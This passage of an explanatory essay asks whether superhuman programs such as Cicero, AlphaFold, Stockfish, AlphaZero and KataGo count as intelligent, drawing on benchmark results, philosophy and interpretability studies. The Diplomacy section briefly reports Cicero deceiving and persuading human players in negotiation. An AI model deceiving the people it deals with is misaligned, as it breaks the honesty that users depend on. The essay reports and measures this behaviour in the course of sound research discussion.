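where τ is how often people would choose the move in that situation, Q is the move's expected score, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose people choose move A 80 percent of the time and move B 20 percent, while their expected scores are 0.2 and 0.3. With λ at 0.1, the planner gives B a probability of about 40 percent. With λ at 0.02, B gets 97 percent. Conversation changes τ, because people who have just agreed to a move are more likely to make it. Cicero can still distrust a promise if breaking it would pay. It used a very small λ to choose its own orders, so it was freer to depart from human habits than it expected others to be.

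Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022, without telling the other players which games included a program. Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 percent. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3 percent. Cicero ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five.

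That is strong human play. Bakhtin and colleagues call it "human-level", without claiming that Cicero was better than the best players. They also suspect that the time limit of five minutes for each round of negotiation helped to hide Cicero's occasional mistakes.

### Whether Cicero won by talking

A player can win at Diplomacy by persuading people or by choosing better moves, and the league results don't separate the two. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) first had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent Cicero's normal messages in some games, only messages about moves in others, and random messages from old games in the rest. The best kind of message brought about 0.2 more supply centres than random ones, with a margin of error that included zero, while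 playing as France rather than Russia brought 2.8 more centres.

Copies of Cicero already choose moves in the same way, so they may have little to gain from talking to one another, and the result can't show how much Cicero's messages affect people. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore also ran two dozen games between Cicero and humans. To measure persuasion, they recorded players' intended moves before negotiation, then checked whether a message had changed their orders. Cicero won nearly every game, even against top players, but it persuaded and deceived people less than other humans did. The players could also reliably tell that it was a program, whereas nobody had asked players in the 2022 league to look for one.

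Cicero won nearly all of these games, a better record than it had in the league, which suggests that its tactics may be stronger than any human's. But two dozen games are few for a game with seven players, and the researchers had designed them to study communication. The best humans were better than Cicero at diplomacy, the skill the game is named after.

### Diplomacy without messages

Other programs play a version of Diplomacy in which players can't send messages and must infer one another's intentions from their moves. DORA, an earlier Meta program that learned without human games, was superhuman in a two-player version. In the seven-player game, it did well against copies of itself but badly among players who behaved like humans.

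Its successor Diplodocus, like Cicero's planner, learned by self-play with a penalty for straying too far from human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tested it in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six humans. When nobody won outright, each player's score was the square of their supply centre count, divided by the sum of all the players' squares. A player with 10 centres, against six players with 4 each, would get 51 percent.

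Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating. This is stronger evidence than Cicero's league results, but because the participants varied so much in ability, a high average may partly reflect how efficiently a player beats beginners. A series of games against only the leading experts would be a better test.

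### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does in the body. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, but measuring the shape, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence.

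John Jumper and colleagues explain the method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). The program first searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences, which contain clues about shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other that preserves the fit, so positions that change together are probably close.

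A neural network then builds two tables, one of the related sequences and one of every pair of positions in the chain, and uses each to refine the other. It has a built-in bias towards geometric consistency, such as the rule that if A is near B and B is near C, A can't be far from C. Another part of the network turns the tables into coordinates by moving and rotating each amino acid into place. The program feeds the result back through the network several times and gives each part of the final structure a confidence score. It was trained on structures that laboratories had published over decades, together with some of its own confident predictions. Scientists disagree about whether it learned any physics from this data.

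### How accurate AlphaFold is

Every two years, researchers test their methods for predicting protein shapes in a competition called CASP. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, leaving out the worst-fitting 5 percent of each chain. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

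CASP also scores predictions out of 100 by averaging the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. If those percentages were 80, 92, 98 and 100, the score would be 92.5. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and the organisers informally consider a score of about 90 comparable with experimental results.

AlphaFold's predictions can be "comparable" to measurements without being able to replace them. Terwilliger and colleagues checked predictions against X-ray data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024). The typical prediction differed from the published structure by about 1 ångström, while two measurements of the same protein in different crystals differed by about 0.6 ångström. Some predictions were wrong even where AlphaFold gave them very high confidence.

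Later versions include AlphaFold-Multimer (2021), which predicts how several proteins fit together, and AlphaFold 3 (2024), which adds DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 3 starts from randomly placed atoms and moves them step by step into a plausible arrangement, a technique that image generators also use. One drawback is that it sometimes predicts an orderly shape for a stretch of protein that has none.

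No person can work out a protein's atomic coordinates unaided, so there is no human champion to beat. The closest equivalents are the top players of Foldit, an online game in which people twist a model protein into shape and software scores the result. *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game* (Cooper et al., 2010) compared them with Rosetta, a leading prediction program of the time, on ten proteins. The players did better on five, about as well on three and worse on two. In 2011 Foldit players produced a model of a viral protein that let scientists solve its structure after more than a decade of failed attempts.

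These players relied on software throughout, and so did AlphaFold 2's rivals at CASP14, some of whom combined programs with expert judgement. AlphaFold 2 beat all of those teams, including the best combinations of people and software that entered in 2020. That is an achievement, but a different one from beating Kasparov or Lee Sedol, who played unaided.

### Five tasks and their yardsticks

In this table, "superhuman" again means better than the best humans. Poker and Diplomacy each have two rows because the evidence differs between versions of each game.

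| Task and program | Compared with | Conditions | Superhuman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: Stockfish | Top players, through ratings and earlier matches | Ordinary chess, even on weak hardware | Shown |
| Go: AlphaGo and successors | Lee Sedol, Ke Jie and other champions | Ordinary Go; odd tactics can still beat some strong programs | Shown |
| Two-player poker: Libratus | Four specialist professionals | 120,000 hands over 20 days | Shown |
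| Six-player poker: Pluribus | Elite professionals | 10,000 hands in the main test, 5,000 against each single opponent | Not shown against the very best; probably better than professionals on average |
| Diplomacy with messages: Cicero | 82 online players, later some top players | 40 fast league games, then two dozen research games | Not shown |
| Diplomacy without messages: Diplodocus | 62 people, from beginners to experts | 200 games, each with one program and six people | Not shown |
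| Protein structure: AlphaFold 2 | Laboratory measurements and rival teams with software | Blind test on unpublished structures | Undefined, since nobody does the task unaided |

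## Intelligence as success at a task

Stockfish, AlphaGo and Libratus are all better at their games than the best people. The simplest argument for calling such programs intelligent has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Doing a certain task well takes intelligence in a human.
2. A program does that task better than any human.
3. So the program has intelligence of some kind.

The conclusion follows only if a task requires the same thing of a machine as of a human, which isn't generally true. A human needs strong legs to cover 100 metres in ten seconds, but a car can do it without legs. The car still has speed, because "speed" describes the result and not the means. People who accept the argument treat "intelligence" as a word for the result, like "speed", while those who reject it think it is closer to a word for the means, like "legs".

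### Definitions in terms of results

Several founders of AI research favoured judging intelligence by results. In 1968, Marvin Minsky described the field as the science of making machines "do things that would require intelligence if done by men" (quoted in Rapaport, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, 2020). Strictly, this leaves open whether the machines are intelligent. Minsky took up that question in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982). He wrote that most people agree computers do many things a person would have to think to do, and asked how a machine could seem to think without actually thinking. He expected most people to answer that the machine produces only a superficial imitation.

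John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" in an article also titled *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). The word "computational" excludes traits such as strength, which also help people achieve goals. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), he quibbled with the idea that computers "imitate" intelligence. He connected intelligence with the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them.

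Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, support the argument less than they may seem to. In a 1976 paper, they defined general intelligence as the ability to act, in any real situation, in ways that suit a system's ends and adapt to the demands of its environment, within limits of speed and complexity. Stockfish can do this only in chess, so it doesn't meet their definition.

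### Where Google DeepMind's scale puts narrow systems

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind propose a scale called Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence). They rate systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general. The table shows some of their narrow examples. The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a chess program is compared with chess players, not with everyone.

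| Level | Standard | Narrow examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early program that moved simulated blocks on typed commands |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri; Watson, IBM's quiz program |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generator DALL-E 2 |
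| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold |

Morris and colleagues call these placements approximate, and a few are debatable. AlphaGo could go one level higher, since its 2017 versions beat the world's top players. AlphaFold is at level 5 because it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists, but that comparison depends on whether the scientists may use a laboratory.

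The table has no poker or Diplomacy programs. Libratus would probably belong at level 5, because it clearly beat four specialists. Pluribus would fit at level 4. Cicero finished in the top 10 percent of league players who played more than one game, which matches the standard for level 3.

Morris and colleagues classify Stockfish as "Superhuman narrow AI" but set aside the question of whether it is intelligent. They rate capabilities rather than the processes behind them, and they agree with Alan Turing that whether a machine can think is separate from what it can do. Their scale therefore supports the argument's second premise, that some programs outperform every human, but does not settle its conclusion.

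### Chess skill and intelligence in people

The first premise is that humans need intelligence to play chess well. Psychologists have tested a related claim, that better players score higher on tests of mental ability. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combines 19 studies with 1,779 participants and reports correlations, which are 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly.

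| Ability | Correlation with chess skill | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Comprehension and knowledge | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Short-term memory | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.37 |
| Processing speed | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.39 |
| Average of these four | 0.24 | 0.19 to 0.28 |
| Full IQ test | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.38 |

The figure for full IQ tests is the least reliable. It comes from only six results, including a correlation of −0.51 in a small group of elite young players. Without that group, the figure rises to 0.24, similar to the other figures.

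A correlation of 0.24 means that reasoning scores account for about 6 percent (0.24 squared) of the variation in chess skill. The other 94 percent is due to practice, starting age and everything else. If someone picks two players at random and guesses that the one with the higher reasoning score is better at chess, the guess will be right about 58 percent of the time, assuming both scores follow a bell curve.

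The correlation with fluid reasoning was 0.32 in groups of young players but only 0.11 in groups of adults, and the adult figure could be due to chance. The correlation was also 0.32 among players without an official rating and 0.14 among rated players. Burgoyne and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from these differences. All the adults had ratings and most of the young players didn't, so the data can't separate the effects of age and skill. The rated players were also unusually similar in strength, which makes any correlation look smaller.

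Chess skill correlated most strongly with numerical ability (0.35), less with verbal ability (0.19), and least with visuospatial ability (0.13).

These numbers are consistent with the first premise, because a task can require a certain amount of intelligence even if having more makes little difference. In the five studies that reported IQ, the players averaged 120.5, higher than about nine people in ten. Serious chess may require above-average intelligence, or more intelligent people may be more attracted to chess, as an earlier review by Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet concluded.

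The numbers undermine a stronger version of the argument, which holds that Stockfish is more intelligent than Magnus Carlsen because it plays better chess. Playing better is an unreliable sign of greater intelligence even when comparing two adults at a chess club.

### Why a sign of ability in people may not be one in a machine

Even a strong correlation between abilities in people might not hold for machines. McCarthy gives the example of digit span, the number of digits that someone can repeat after hearing them once. Children with a long digit span tend to do well at other mental tasks, perhaps because digit span reflects how much information they can work with at once. But even a very limited computer can repeat a million digits, and that doesn't mean it is good at reading comprehension.

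The test works for children because their minds are built alike. If one capacity limits performance on many tasks, a child's result on one task is evidence about the others. A computer's storage has no such connection to its other abilities, so the same result from a computer is not evidence about them.

Chess may be a similar case. McCarthy thought that chess programs used fewer intellectual mechanisms than human players and compensated with huge amounts of computation. Stockfish plays far better than a human grandmaster but can't recognise faces, follow a conversation or learn another game, all of which the grandmaster can do.

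### The calculator and the thermostat

The argument from success also applies to a pocket calculator. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers in one's head takes exceptional mental ability. A calculator does it almost instantly, so by the same reasoning it has intelligence of some kind. The premise that the task takes intelligence is at least as plausible for multiplication as for chess, since psychologists use mathematical problems to measure intelligence.

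*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another Google DeepMind paper, lists chess, Go, shogi and protein structure prediction as tasks at which AI is superhuman, and notes that computers have long outperformed people at arithmetic. Yet the Levels of AGI scale puts calculator software at level 0, which means it doesn't count as AI. It would be at level 5 if performance were the only criterion, so the scale must also use another.

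A thermostat is a problem for McCarthy's definition because it achieves the goal of keeping a room at the right temperature. McCarthy was willing to describe even thermostats in mental terms. The philosopher John Searle, quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), once asked him what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy said it had three: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that the temperature is fine. Searle told the story to show how absurd the view was. McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that such descriptions can be correct if people apply them conservatively, and that they are sometimes the only brief way to express what is known about a machine's state.

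Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way helps an observer understand its behaviour, according to Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*. By this definition, Stockfish seems to have a goal and a thermostat doesn't. Talking about a thermostat's goals adds little for someone who knows that it is a switch that responds to temperature. Nobody can follow Stockfish's millions of calculations, but anyone who assumes that it is trying to win can predict that it will capture an undefended queen.

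Under one test, a system has a goal if assuming so is the easiest way to predict what it will do. This test works less well for a calculator, which would count as having a goal because the easiest way to predict what it will display is to assume that it is trying to give the right answer. The result also depends on the observer, so a thermostat could count as having a goal for a child but not for an engineer.

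A defender of the argument could instead require that the task be too large for exhaustive calculation. Chess meets this condition, since Stockfish can't calculate every line to the end and has to select which ones to examine. The condition would exclude thermostats and calculators, which can complete their tasks in full. It would include software that plans routes for delivery fleets, which few people call intelligent, though a defender could accept that. A bigger problem is that the condition concerns how a machine gets its results. An impossibly large table listing a good move for every chess position would win as often as Stockfish without examining any lines, and anyone who would deny that the table is intelligent is no longer judging by success alone.

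### What "of some kind" means

The alternative is to accept that calculators are slightly intelligent. McCarthy wrote that intelligence comes in various kinds and degrees, and that programs that perform impressively using well-understood mechanisms should count as "somewhat intelligent".

However, to say that Stockfish is more intelligent than a calculator, we need a scale that covers both. Elo ratings only compare players of the same game. Comparing them with people covers both machines but puts both at the top. McCarthy looked at the mechanisms a program uses, so he didn't judge by results alone either.

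The claim that a program has a particular kind of intelligence is ambiguous. "Stockfish has chess intelligence" might just mean that it plays chess well, in which case the conclusion is true but only repeats the second premise, that Stockfish plays chess well. It might instead mean that Stockfish shares something with intelligent people, such as the ability to look ahead and compare outcomes. That would be a discovery about Stockfish, but its victories alone can't establish it, because a program could win in some other way. Or the phrase might suggest that Stockfish would be good at tasks other than chess, which is false.

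The argument is therefore sound only when its conclusion claims very little. The success account still has some use. For someone playing against Stockfish, what matters is how good its moves are, and a word for the ability to reach a goal by whatever means is convenient.

### The AI effect

Supporters of the success account often complain that people stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a pattern called the "AI effect". In *CV*, a page on his website, the computer scientist Larry Tesler gives his version of the complaint, which he dates to about 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." People usually misquote him as saying that *artificial* intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet.

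The misquotation is closer to a remark by Bertram Raphael, whom Rapaport quotes as calling AI a collective name for problems that people don't yet know how to solve properly by computer. Raphael was describing a research field, where people naturally move on from problems they have solved. Tesler was accusing many people of defining humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and so insisting that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

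Chess is the best-known example. In 1958 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In a 2025 Scientific American article, *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard writes that chess suddenly mattered less to the discussion after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He sees the same pattern in later successes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, meaning that human judges couldn't reliably tell it from a person in a text conversation, but this barely made the news. A friend of his suggested that most people in 1995 would have said such systems had humanlike intelligence. Béchard also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people dismiss each newly automated ability as merely mechanical in order to keep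 humanity special.

Critics can reply that each success taught people something about the task. Hofstadter, for example, predicted in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Many people who regarded chess as a test of intelligence probably believed something similar. Deep Blue proved them wrong, because it beat the world champion and could do nothing else. They could then stop using chess as a test without changing what they meant by intelligence, just as a doctor might stop using a blood test after learning that healthy people often test positive.

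Go is a less clear example. In 2007 McCarthy called the poor play of Go programs a "scandalous weakness". He thought the programs lacked a mechanism that people use to divide the board into smaller areas, analyse each one and then consider how they affect one another. Nine years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, although nobody had written such a mechanism into it. Its win shows that programmers needed to understand less about Go than McCarthy supposed, but playing Go may still require such a mechanism, since AlphaGo's networks might have learned something similar from their training games.

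The critics' reply also fails if their only evidence that a task needs no intelligence is that a machine has done it. By that rule no machine could ever count as intelligent, and Tesler's accusation would be fair. Critics of Deep Blue had independent evidence, because its builders could explain how it chose its moves and it could do nothing except play chess. Critics of a general system such as GPT-6 Astra have a harder case to make, because they can't say it does only one thing.

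Not all critics have changed their standards. Searle may have been wrong, but he argued as early as 1980, 17 years before Deep Blue's victory, that running a program is never enough for understanding, however well the program performs.

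## Intelligence as what happens inside the system

On an inner-process account, whether a move is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. Someone who holds this view can call Stockfish intelligent but not a giant table that lists a good move for every position, even if both play the same moves.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block defends this view with an imaginary machine. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, rather than being cleverer than someone else. He argues that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even if one were fully intelligent and the other not at all.

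Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. A person can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. An enormous team of programmers writes down every one in which one party's replies all make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's answer, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

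Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. Jones seems brilliant until people find out how he does it.

One objection is that the same is true of any program, since programmers write them all. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children have their own even though their parents helped produce it. He also doesn't require a machine to work like a human brain. His argument excludes only systems that echo answers somebody else worked out.

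Another objection is that the machine couldn't exist. Block estimates that it would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ recorded conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that it only has to be logically possible, because an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. That seems right against the claim that "intelligent" simply means able to give sensible answers. But the imaginary machine is a poor reason to doubt that a real program is intelligent. No real program has room for that many conversations, so one that copes with a vast range of situations must be doing something else. A defender of the success account can give up the definition and still treat wide success as strong evidence of intelligence.

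The defender could also change the definition to require that a system give sensible answers without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block points out that this makes the inner process part of the definition. He adds that human brains might fail the condition, since they may only delay this exponential growth long enough to be useful. Stockfish would fail it, because pruning slows the exponential growth of its search but doesn't stop it.

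### Chess by table

Partial tables of this kind exist for chess. Endgame tables cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and a program that consults them plays those positions perfectly. They contain more than 400 trillion positions. The computer scientist John Tromp estimated that chess has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so a complete table would need roughly 10³⁰ times as many entries.

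Endgame tables are in one way a better example than Block's machine, because nobody thought of the moves in them. A computer started from the final positions, such as checkmates, and worked backwards to find every position from which a player can force a win. Some of those wins take more than 500 moves, and no human could have found them. Programmers needed intelligence to devise this method, but a program can play these endgames better than any grandmaster just by looking up the answer, which takes no intelligence.

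Stockfish can consult endgame tables when few pieces remain, but for most of a game it has to search. Neural networks can't be tables either. A closely studied version of Leela's network has 109 million adjustable numbers, far too few to store an answer for each position, so it must have learned something that carries over from one position to another. Block's argument doesn't settle whether that something amounts to intelligence. He says his machine lacks the necessary "richness" of processing, but admits he can't say much about what this richness is.

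### Searle's chess room

John Searle's objection applies to every program, however it works. He presented a chess version in The New York Review of Books in 1999, while reviewing a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. A man who doesn't know chess sits in a locked room. People pass him symbols that represent chess positions, though he doesn't know that. He uses a rulebook to work out which symbols to pass back. If the rulebook is good enough, he wins, and the people outside conclude that he understands chess.

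In Searle's chess room thought experiment, a man wins games by following a program for manipulating symbols that mean nothing to him. People outside the room are wrong to think he understands chess, and Searle argues that a computer running the same program doesn't understand it either. Deep Blue's symbols stood for chess pieces only because people used them that way, and they could just as well have represented baseball plays or dance steps. Searle thinks neural networks make no difference, since a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a network can.

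Searle accepts that people can call a chess computer more intelligent than Kasparov if they only mean that it gets better results, a sense of the word he calls "observer-relative". He says that neither the computer nor a pocket calculator has any intelligence in the sense that involves having a mind. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes a later passage in which Searle infers that superintelligent computers are "not a real danger".

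Kurzweil answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the understanding belongs to the whole, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. Searle replied that the man doesn't understand because he can't get from the symbols to what they mean, and that the whole system can't either.

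Searle's reply is more convincing for language than for chess. The word "hamburger" refers to something outside language, and nothing in the room connects the symbol with the food. But a bishop is just a piece that moves diagonally. Someone who knew all the rules under different names would know what a bishop is. The man in the room doesn't know the rules, because his book lists what to write without the reasons. A program that represents pieces, threats and consequences seems to have a better claim to understand chess than one that only lists answers.

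Searle wouldn't accept this, because he thinks no amount of symbol manipulation is enough. He says that even if computers do everything Kurzweil predicts, it would be irrelevant to whether they have minds. Experiments on chess programs are therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who agrees with him.

### Dennett's reply to people who dismiss Deep Blue

Daniel Dennett drew the opposite lesson from Deep Blue's victory. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007), he asks "what do neurons know about chess?" Kasparov's brain is made of parts that know nothing about chess, yet it still has to get from a position to a move. Dennett argues that, as far as anyone knows, it does this by searching many possibilities and skipping the unpromising ones. Deep Blue's designers did much of its analysis in advance, but other players, coaches and books had done the same for Kasparov. Dennett adds that saying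 Kasparov used "intuition" only means he couldn't explain how he found the move.

Dennett calls his general idea "competence without comprehension". In *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, Dennett (2009) credits Charles Darwin and Alan Turing with versions of it. Natural selection produces well-designed animals without understanding design, and a computer can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. In a talk for Big Think, Dennett says that comprehension is the effect of having many competences, whereas people usually assume that comprehension comes first and makes them competent.

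He is right that ignorant parts can make up a system that understands. But he goes too far in claiming that there is no evidence that Kasparov's methods were very different from Deep Blue's. De Groot's chess master considered a few dozen positions before moving, while Deep Blue examined millions every second. The master's brain may also have searched a great deal unconsciously, but nobody has shown that it did.

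Dennett's view also leaves open which competences add up to comprehension. Deep Blue had only one competence, so even someone who agrees with him could say that it played chess without understanding it. A reasonable test is whether a system represents the important features of a position, uses those representations to choose its moves, and still represents the features correctly when the position is unusual. Researchers have tested neural networks for all three.

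### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a useful case because it was trained without human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts inside its network.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used positions from 100,000 human games. Software scored each position for more than a hundred concepts, such as whether a player has both bishops or how safe the king is. The researchers then fed the same positions to AlphaZero's network and recorded the numbers its units produced. For each concept, they trained a "probe", a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the concept's score. A probe is deliberately simple, so it can succeed only if the network has already computed most of the information needed for the score.

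For concepts with a numerical score, they measured success as

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors) ÷ (the squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe would score 1, and one no better than guessing the average would score 0. The most demanding concept was the overall score that Stockfish 8 gives a position. The probe for it did very badly early in training, but after 64,000 training steps it scored above 0.75 from the tenth of the network's 20 layers onwards. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which the network can't represent without computing something about what the opponent could do.

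McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's prediction was furthest from Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. The network had apparently taken the capture into account, whereas Stockfish leaves captures to its search.

Probes failed for some concepts, many of them involving pawns. Even a successful probe shows only that information is present in the network, not that the network uses it. The network might instead represent something that usually accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures correlation, not causation.

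Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They extracted candidates from the network's internal numbers and chose chess positions that illustrated each one. Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions that used the same concepts. All four improved. With so few players, though, luck or ordinary practice could explain some of the gain.

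People can learn from a system that has no concepts. In the 1990s, the grandmaster John Nunn wrote books about endgames by studying endgame tables, which contain only results. The evidence that AlphaZero has concepts of its own is that Schut and colleagues found them inside the network. The grandmasters' improvement suggests that these concepts were about chess and not just statistical noise.

### Look-ahead in Leela

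Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether a network uses what it represents. They studied Leela's network without its usual search, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, which lets researchers see where it stores information.

The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A player who sees why the knight move works must have thought about h4, although no piece moves there until White's second move.

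To find out whether the network does something similar, Jenner and colleagues ran it on the puzzle and then on a slightly altered board that changed its preferred move. They copied the numbers for one square, at one layer, from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much this reduced the network's probability of choosing the right move. A large drop meant that the overwritten numbers were important.

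The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Overwriting it in the tenth layer had an average effect large enough to reduce the probability of the right first move from 50 percent to 13 percent. Overwriting the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle would reduce it only from 50 percent to about 37 percent. This comparison leaves out the altered square and the square where the first move lands, which matter for obvious reasons.

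They also found a connection that often carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's. It is a single number out of about 1.5 million of the same type. When they set it to zero, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was large enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less. A probe predicted where the player's second move would land with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same probe on a network with random weights.

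This is better evidence than McGrath and colleagues had, because changing the network's internal numbers changed its choice. But it comes from puzzles that the network had solved and that the researchers chose because look-ahead would help. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply wasn't a capture on the square the player had just moved to. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they don't know whether the network compares several lines, as a person or a search program would.

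Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same tests to puzzles that Leela's network "forgets", meaning it favours the right move partway through its layers but not at the end. The paper attributes this to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. People do something similar when they calculate a good sacrifice and then reject it because it looks wrong.

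There is now direct evidence that a network playing chess does some calculating of moves and some judging of positions. This is evidence of intelligence if intelligence in chess consists of those two activities, but not if it requires awareness.

### A trick that beats KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly by self-play and plays far better than any human in ordinary games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained solely to beat it. That program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well by normal standards.

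A Go player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and usually loses the game because it has lost so many stones.

People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacking program's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs.

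In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three ways to fix the problem. They tested a version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions constructed by hand. They repeatedly trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to resist it. They also built a Go program with a different kind of network, in case the fault lay in the usual design, which combines information from neighbouring points. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the ring.

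Human players know that a group with no empty points next to it is captured, and they apply this to rings as easily as to any other shape. KataGo's network seems to have learned something that matches the rule in almost every normal game but fails for rings. Its search follows the rules exactly, but the network guides the search, so it finds the capture too late to save the ring.

The same thing could happen with the chess concepts in AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues tested their probes on positions from human games. AlphaZero's version of "king safety" could match the human concept in all of those positions but differ from it in unusual positions that nobody has tested.

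### Whether structure predictors learned physics

Scientists disagree similarly about AlphaFold. A protein tends to settle into a low-energy shape. A program that had learned the physics of folding would therefore contain something like an energy function, which scores how well a sequence of amino acids fits a shape.

In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (2022), Roney and Ovchinnikov tested whether AlphaFold 2 had learned an energy function. They withheld the related sequences it normally relies on and gave it one sequence together with a candidate shape. AlphaFold's output let them rank good and bad candidates as accurately as the best methods of the time. They concluded that it had learned an approximate energy function, and that it mainly needs the related sequences to find a roughly correct starting shape. AlphaFold may instead have learned what real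 proteins usually look like, which would also help it rank candidates.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested four newer programs, including AlphaFold 3, on proteins that don't occur in nature (*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, 2025). The programs predict where small molecules bind to proteins. One test involved an enzyme with a pocket that holds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. In one version, the researchers replaced the amino acids around the pocket with glycine, which is too small to make most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. The programs still tended to put ATP in the pocket, and some predictions had atoms overlapping, which is physically impossible.

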